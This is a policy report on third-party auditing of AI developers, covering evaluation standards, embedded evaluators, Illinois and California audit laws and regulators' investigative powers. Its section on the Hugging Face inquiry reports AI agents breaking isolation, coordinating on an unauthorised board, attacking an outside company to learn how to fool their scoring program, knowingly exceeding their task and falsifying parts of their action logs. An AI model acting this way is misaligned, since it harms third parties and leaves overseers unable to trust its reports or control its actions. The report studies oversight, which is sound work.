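Every contract sets different terms, and readers need to know them to interpret a report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that evaluate AI, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions its staff worked under at OpenAI.

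Evaluations should be easier to compare if evaluators disclose the conditions they worked under. Suppose two evaluators both report that they found no sign of deception. One chose its own tests and could publish freely, while the other examined a few transcripts that the company had selected. The first finding deserves more weight, but readers can see why only if both evaluators disclose their conditions in a comparable form.

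AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that insists on its conditions may lose access to a company that can find someone less demanding. AEF-1 would have more force if the leading evaluators all refused to work on worse terms, or if governments or large customers disregarded evaluations that did not meet it. It also doesn't settle details of embedded evaluations, such as whether an evaluator may read internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

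### Auditing the organisation as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in January 2026, before either company had announced embedded evaluators. They want auditors to assess the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its security and how its managers make decisions about safety. A model that passes every test might still be dangerous if thieves can copy it or managers ignore warnings about it. It can also do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer.

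The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, automatically monitor fast-changing software, and carry out extra reviews after a serious incident or major release.

The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

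| Level | What the auditors do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; this was the best existing practice in January 2026 |
| **AAL-2** | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| **AAL-3** | Take still less on trust, and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
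| **AAL-4** | Gather enough evidence to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for every frontier developer and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The level describes the audit, so a higher level does not mean a safer company. A developer could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-2 if the AAL-2 auditors checked something that the AAL-1 auditors had taken on trust.

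The top two levels are out of reach because auditors still get most of their evidence from the company they are auditing. To rule out deception, they would have to be able to detect a model the company had not disclosed or logs it had edited. Checks on computing power could help only if the auditors could verify the company's figures themselves. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs are not yet practical for the largest models.

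Another obstacle is that many audit organisations specialise in one subject, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that they form consortia to audit a whole company. The researchers also want funders to pay for research on the missing tools, and they want the leading companies to let auditors try out AAL-3 methods before anyone depends on them.

Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and all three organisations now do embedded work. These organisations know the practical problems well, but they would also benefit if companies had to admit more auditors. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

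On this scale, METR's access at Anthropic seems deep enough for parts of an AAL-2 audit. But its November reports concern AI that speeds up or automates research, and an AAL-2 audit would need to examine the company much more broadly.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

A break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders a chance to investigate a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, on tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face.

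OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It first invited them back to clarify how it had put the data together and to allow more experiments. It later did so again to supply a more complete set of transcripts, after METR had pointed out gaps.

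The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they collaborated and how they reasoned. The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including their reasoning. METR took no fee but used free model access worth roughly $400,000.

The evidence was enough to establish the outline of the incident. About 1,200 agents used the main unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The transcripts also showed that agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and joined anyway.

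In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the falsifications found were small, so they probably don't affect the main findings. But an auditor who relies on an AI system's logs now has to consider that the system may have altered them.

The amount of material was another problem. To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three people would have had to read about 70 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their figures for what most of the agents in the transcripts were doing are therefore estimates, while the quoted messages are firmer evidence.

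The inquiry could not explain why OpenAI's models behaved this way. It did not cover related incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers also could not query the main model to see whether it would still join an attack under different conditions. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

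OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that the report noted every other redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also published its own account, which METR neither saw in advance nor verified.

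In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which even unpaid evaluators face.

### Are embedded evaluators worth having?

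The best argument for embedding auditors is that some evidence exists only inside the company. An outsider can't observe a training run, see how staff use an unreleased model or check whether the monitoring system covers every agent. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine its largest reinforcement-learning run and look for failures that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, which it couldn't do by testing only the finished model.

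Embedding auditors should also save time. METR's first visit to OpenAI after the break-in began on 29 July, more than two weeks after the end of the period it was investigating. A team already in the building, with approved equipment and some knowledge of the systems, could have started almost at once. Employees may be more willing to confide in auditors they know, though they can't do so freely if the company has to approve the conversation.

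Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

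The social ties are a conflict of interest, but METR's record suggests that they have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. It called the company's evidence inadequate in May and disagreed with it about the warning threshold in November, though both times it agreed that the overall risk was low. Neither review required METR to tell a company that a model worth billions is too dangerous to use, which is much harder than criticising a survey.

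Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes. An AI company could make its evaluators more secure by guaranteeing them access for several years and letting someone other than its managers decide whether to remove them. Transluce can already take disputes about access and redactions to the board committee that will receive its full report, but it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the deeper assessment planned for early 2027.

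Training more evaluators would ease the staff shortage, but it will take time. For now, METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public knows about both. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's work, which is difficult when the evidence must stay on the developer's premises.

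The assessments also cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI's first phase focuses on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, and on the safeguards against this during training and internal use. These are sensible priorities after the break-in at Hugging Face, but they leave out most of the social effects that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. For example, OpenAI's four assessments will provide little information about how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm, so anyone who wants to know still has to test ChatGPT from outside.

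## What do the audit laws passed in 2026 require?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited METR and the other evaluators working inside them. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, and California will require the first audits of some companion chatbots by 2029. In both states, the audited company will choose and pay its auditor. California also passed two laws about auditors. The California legislature rewrote its bills so heavily before passing them that many earlier descriptions no longer match the law.

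### Illinois: yearly audits of frontier developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them.

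The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

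From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages these risks. It must cover, for example, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

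The yearly audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor has to check compliance with only one section of the Act, which contains the duties about frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. Some lawyers, including Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* and the law firm Cooley, describe the audits more broadly, as checking compliance with the whole Act.

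The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, their method and the kinds of information they reviewed.

Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can make them work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to the models. An auditor who wanted to test the models would have to argue that the tests were necessary to judge compliance, and the company might reply that its own test records were enough.

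The Act forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, it does not bar auditors who have recently sold the company related services or limit how long one firm can audit the same company. No public body has to approve the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Act does not give either office a right to the unredacted report.

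Only the attorney general can sue over violations. The penalty for skipping an audit, or for failing to follow the framework, is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit of a frontier developer would also cost roughly $1 million, so bad publicity would probably deter companies more than the fine.

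### What a clean report would leave out

A developer that passes the Illinois audit will have done what its own framework describes. The framework may still be weak, because the Act lists the topics it must cover but lets the developer set its own thresholds for danger and choose its own safeguards. PwC's assessments of Facebook had much the same limit, because they measured the company against its own description of its privacy programme.

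A company's framework has to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework had included a commitment to keep agents isolated from one another, an auditor could have reported that the company broke it when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Without that commitment, the auditor might have found nothing to report.

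The penalty for breaking a framework may also encourage companies to write vague ones, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training when a specific test gives a specific result. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This duty could take auditors further, because to check it properly they would have to compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence, much as METR did when it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. The Act does not specify how deeply an auditor should look, and a company paying for its own audit has little reason to ask for a deeper one.

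The audit does not cover most everyday harms, including bias, addiction and bad medical advice. It also does not cover models trained with less computing power than the threshold, however capable they are.

Still, the Illinois law avoids two of the problems that weakened New York City's audits of hiring tools. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that file. Outsiders will therefore know which listed companies owe an audit, although they cannot easily check whether an unlisted company has passed the computing threshold. The state will also get a copy of every audit report, though it may be redacted.

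### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes them as a framework for independent audits. Neither law requires any company to have an independent audit.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is a private auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether they are competent and independent enough. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses the market rate, as long as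 the fee does not depend on the result.

An early version of the bill, described in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Later versions replaced this with a state commission on AI safety, which the legislature also dropped. Under the final law, the fact that a company was audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

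Dropping the presumption removed the main reason for a developer to hire an IVO, but it was probably the right choice. A certificate that protected companies in court would have been very valuable, and given how company-paid auditors behaved in Gujarat, some developers would have looked for the certifier most likely to grant one. IVOs will now depend on demand from customers, insurers and investors, and nobody knows how much there will be.

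AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, the enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids anyone who is not on the register from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The ban is narrower than some summaries suggest. A newspaper that tests a chatbot's answers, for example, is not auditing internal controls and should not need to register.

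To register, auditors pay a yearly fee and describe their services, qualifications and methods. They do not have to pass an examination, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse them, so a listing is better evidence of an auditor's identity than of its quality.

The rules on auditors' conduct are more substantial. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past year. They must keep their evidence for ten years. Each report must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Such disclosures would have made several of the New York audits look much less impressive. However, the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

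Some rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate the auditor and remove it from the register. The law does not provide for routine inspections like those American accounting firms undergo, so the agency may never examine an auditor whose clients are all satisfied.

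Running the register could be expensive for such a small industry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it. If fees had to cover $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year, which an accounting firm could pay more easily than a university laboratory.

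### Companion chatbots

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, makes audits compulsory for operators that let children use companion chatbots. These are roughly chatbots that can serve a user as a friend or confidant. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires these operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. By default, children can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. These rules take effect in July 2027.

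Each operator must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it launches its first chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change that, according to its own risk assessment, increases the danger to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, even if they make only companion chatbots.

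The auditor describes the operator's policies, safeguards and internal controls, and the tests of whether those safeguards work. It also reports any material deviations from the law. The law gives the auditor access to necessary documents but does not specifically require it to test the chatbot. This is a missed opportunity because many of the rules are easy to test from outside. An auditor could register an account as a 13-year-old, hold a few hundred scripted conversations and count how often the chatbot flirted or discouraged the user from taking a break.

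An earlier California Legislature analysis describes a stronger bill, which provided for yearly audits and had the attorney general set standards for the auditors and receive every full report, which the office could share with qualified researchers. Under the final law, the attorney general receives a summary that the operator writes, and can demand the full report only "for cause". The operator can redact trade secrets and private information from the full report, and the attorney general must keep the report confidential, although prosecutors may use it to enforce the law. The public gets a high-level summary.

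The legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit clause. One included its own independence rules and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed. The version that applies leaves those matters to AB 1405, whose rules bind only registered auditors. The register need not open until the deadline for the first chatbot audits, so an operator could finish its first audit in 2028 with an auditor whom those rules do not cover. SB 1119 would still require the auditor to be "independent", but it does not define the word. The agency could close this gap by opening the register a year early.

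Penalties under SB 1119 could be much larger than those in Illinois. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can also sue. If the violation is a missing audit, a court would first have to decide which children it had affected.

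### Virginia, Congress and the European Union

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license IVOs and make recommendations. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them.

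In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted the Great American AI Act, under which licensed IVOs would verify frontier developers twice a year. It is a discussion draft, not yet a formal bill.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to complete a conformity assessment before they put a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, on the market. For most uses, the company does the assessment itself. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an approved outside body to do it unless they have fully applied official standards.

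Where an outside body is involved, it can examine the data used to train and test the system, and it can demand access to the model if other methods have failed. The company normally chooses and pays this body, but a public regulator assesses biometric systems for the police, immigration or asylum authorities.

In June 2026, the EU postponed the date when these assessments become compulsory. It moved the date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

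The table compares the laws once they are fully in force.

| Law | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What may the auditor see? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315**, yearly audits of large frontier developers | The developer | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary to judge compliance | The developer must publish the result; the attorney general can sue over violations |
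| **California SB 1119**, audits of companion chatbots every two years | The operator, from registered auditors | The operator | Necessary documents | The operator must publish a summary; prosecutors can sue over violations |
| **California SB 813**, voluntary assessments by IVOs | The client, from organisations the state has designated | Usually the client | Whatever the contract allows | Nobody |
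| **California AB 1405**, register of auditors | The client, from registered auditors | Usually the client | Whatever the contract or another law allows | Nobody under this law, though the state can remove an auditor from the register |
| **EU AI Act**, conformity assessment of high-risk systems | Usually no outside auditor; otherwise mostly the company, from approved bodies | The company | Technical records and data, and sometimes the model | The company cannot sell the system until it passes |

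### Support and opposition

Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill while industry trade groups opposed it. Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator. Both companies already publish frameworks and admit outside assessors, so a yearly audit against a framework they wrote themselves would require little more of them, though their support does not prove that the law is weak.

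Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, argued for safeguards before a preventable catastrophe occurs (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Supporters in California relied more on a comparison with finance. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told legislators that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal.

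The comparison is only partly apt. Auditors of listed American companies work to detailed standards and face public inspections. Illinois requires private auditors but does not provide for similar inspections of their work. The state requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed theirs for company accounts, and nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for the safety of frontier models.

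Business groups cited this lack of standards as a reason not to act now. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The final text includes rules on independence and what a report must contain, but her objection still has some force because the bill does not set a technical standard. Auditors must instead follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

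*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column republished by an accounting magazine, complains that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". This is nearly true, because few people outside the companies evaluate frontier AI full-time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

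The shortage is less serious for the audit Illinois requires. Few companies meet both thresholds, so a few teams could audit all of them. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures is also easier than measuring how dangerous a model is. And an auditor can qualify by contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could supply the auditing experience and hire specialists for the rest.

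MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the start date gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. A legal requirement should speed this up, because few people will train as auditors if no one has to pay for audits. But California's criteria for IVOs are due the day the Illinois audits begin, so the first Illinois auditors may have to plan their work without them.

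Companies also worry about having to satisfy a different law in each state. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork in which, for example, a developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York but within 15 days in California. The problem is still mostly hypothetical for audits, since neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to be audited. SB 1119 also accepts an audit of similar scope done for another law. Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal law instead of its own, but not another state's law.

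The Trump administration opposed state regulation of AI developers. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Illinois and other states went ahead six months after the president warned them not to. Even the states that passed these laws want Congress to act. Newsom called for national rules when he signed the California bills, and Pritzker asked the incoming Democratic Congress for them in November (Malevska, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, 2026). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, on the condition that states keep their own powers over the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

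Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers secret, applies to the process. If companies then route their frankest risk assessments through lawyers, auditors may never see them. The Illinois Act entitles auditors to the materials they need but does not specify what happens when a company claims those materials are privileged.

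## What audit powers do consumer-protection and data-protection authorities already have?

Some public authorities can already demand an AI company's records, question its staff or enter its offices, while Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in 2028 and California's first chatbot audits are due by 2029. The authorities' powers come from laws on misleading advertising, unfair lending, personal data and online platforms, most of which predate chatbots. Authorities have rarely used these powers on AI, and Britain's best-documented audits of AI companies went ahead only because the companies agreed.

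| Authority | Can it act without suspecting a breach? | What can it compel? | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)**, US consumer protection | Only for general studies | Documents, written answers, testimony | Rite Aid order; study of companion chatbots |
| **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)**, US lending and payments | Yes | Full examinations of the companies it supervises | Examinations of credit-scoring models |
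| **California's privacy agency** | Yes, if a company's use of data is risky enough | Audits, with or without notice | No AI audit publicly known |
| **Data-protection authorities in the EU** | Yes | Information, data, entry to premises | Cases such as Foodinho, a delivery company |
| **Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)**, UK data protection | Yes | Entry, documents, explanations, a report at the company's expense | Consensual audits of recruitment tools; audits of police facial recognition |
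| **European Commission**, for the largest platforms | Yes | Entry, data, explanations of algorithms | Demands for records of X's feed |
| **EU AI Office**, for general-purpose models | Yes, to investigate systemic risks | Access to models, including source code | No evaluation publicly known |

### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Neither test is limited to particular technologies, so the ban covers both a chatbot advertised with an invented accuracy rate and a shop camera that gets innocent customers accused of theft.

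The FTC's main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The commissioners first authorise an investigation into a type of conduct. The FTC can then order anyone it believes has relevant material to hand over documents, answer questions in writing or testify. If a company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The demand does not give the FTC a general right to enter a company's premises and inspect a system. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year authorisation covering AI products, so staff no longer need a new authorisation for each investigation.

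Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement that typically binds the company for 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering consumers' money. But a company that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. An order can also impose duties that the general law does not, such as the outside privacy assessments that Facebook had to commission.

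The order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, shows what this process can do about a deployed AI system. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The software compared customers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of people, often using poor images from security cameras or employees' phones, and alerted staff when it found a match. The FTC alleged that it produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian.

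Much of the FTC's case concerned Rite Aid's failure to test the software's accuracy before using it, enforce standards for the images, and track how often the alerts were wrong. The FTC could therefore argue that the practice was unfair without deciding what error rate would have been acceptable. This is a useful precedent because regulators rarely have an agreed pass mark for an AI system.

In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an order that barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Before using any similar system later, it would have to assess the risks and test for errors and bias, then repeat the tests at least yearly and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid would have run these tests itself. The order required an outside assessor only for information security.

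Rite Aid had switched the system off more than three years before the order, around the time Reuters exposed it. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, so it will remain unknown how well the testing duties would have worked. The FTC can also cancel an order. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the agency was instructed in President Trump's AI plan to review orders that burden AI innovation.

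### Studies under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they approve characters, how they make money from users' attention, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*.

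A study like this produces evidence that outside testers cannot get, such as results a company never published. But the company writes the answers, and the FTC does not test the chatbot as part of the order. A company that has never measured how often its chatbot flirts with children can truthfully reply that it has no figures. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem. Technology companies sometimes tell regulators they don't hold certain information, or choose not to study their own systems, and regulators often lack an explicit power to make them run the missing test.

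These studies can also take years. The FTC questioned nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A 6(b) study does not itself lead to penalties, though the FTC can use what it learns to decide whom to investigate.

On 30 September 2026, news organisations reported that the FTC, which had earlier studied chatbots, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links the investigation to growing concern that AI could seriously endanger people. The FTC was preparing to request documents and executives' testimony, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026).

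The FTC has a small staff for this work. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the staff from about 1,300 at the start of the year to about 1,100. The same staff also enforce competition law and police fraud across most of the American economy. An Office of Technology, created in 2023, supplies technical experts to the investigators.

Its priorities also depend heavily on who runs it, because the commissioners choose whether to use the ban on deception to investigate children's safety or a chatbot's politics. President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the three Republicans in office that September voted unanimously for the chatbot study. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy about alleged political bias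 in chatbots.

### Examiners who need no suspicion

Government inspectors routinely examine American banks without accusing them of wrongdoing. Sections 1024 to 1026 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 extend this approach to consumer protection. The CFPB can examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, mortgage and payday lenders of any size, and some other large financial companies. Its examiners check whether a company obeys the law and look for risks to consumers. Cohen and colleagues treat these sections and section 6(b) as models for the powers they want other agencies to have.

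An examination usually starts with a request for records. Examiners then review the company's policies, interview staff and check a sample of accounts, on site or remotely. They send the company a confidential report listing what it has to fix, and can refer serious violations for enforcement.

In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from examinations of lenders that used complex credit-scoring models, some with more than 1,000 input variables. Examiners found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. Using open-source software, they then found alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting repayment about as well. The bureau told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves. The examiners went further than auditors in New York, who calculate an impact ratio, by testing whether the disparity was avoidable. The bureau did not name the lenders, so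 outsiders can't check the analysis.

The work came just before a change of government. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head ordered staff to stop most activity, including examinations. An April memo called for halving the number of examinations, and the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. In November the bureau proposed to drop the rule under which a lending practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The bureau still has the legal power to examine lenders, but without that rule, examiners who found a gap like the one in the credit models would have much less basis for demanding a change.

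### State authorities

Every American state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can usually demand documents and testimony before suing. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and Texas alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle Massachusetts's allegations that it had failed to test its lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

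Both cases treat AI as an ordinary product and need no AI-specific law. But such cases depend on an attorney general with the interest and staff to bring them, and outsiders see the result, not the evidence. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets the state's attorney general demand a high-level description of an AI system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, but only after someone has complained.

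California's privacy agency has a more explicit audit power. It can audit a business without notice when it is investigating a possible violation, when the business has broken privacy law before, or when the business's handling of personal data poses a significant risk. The law covers job applicants as well as customers. From 2027, auditors can also check whether a business follows state rules on automated decisions, such as telling people about the system and letting them opt out in certain cases. The agency oversees the privacy practices of much of the technology industry, and voters guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

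### Audits under European data-protection law

Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives every national data-protection authority the power to carry out audits, even without a complaint. An authority can demand any information it needs, get access to personal data and enter premises, subject to national rules on searches. If it finds a violation, it can order changes, ban the processing of data or impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

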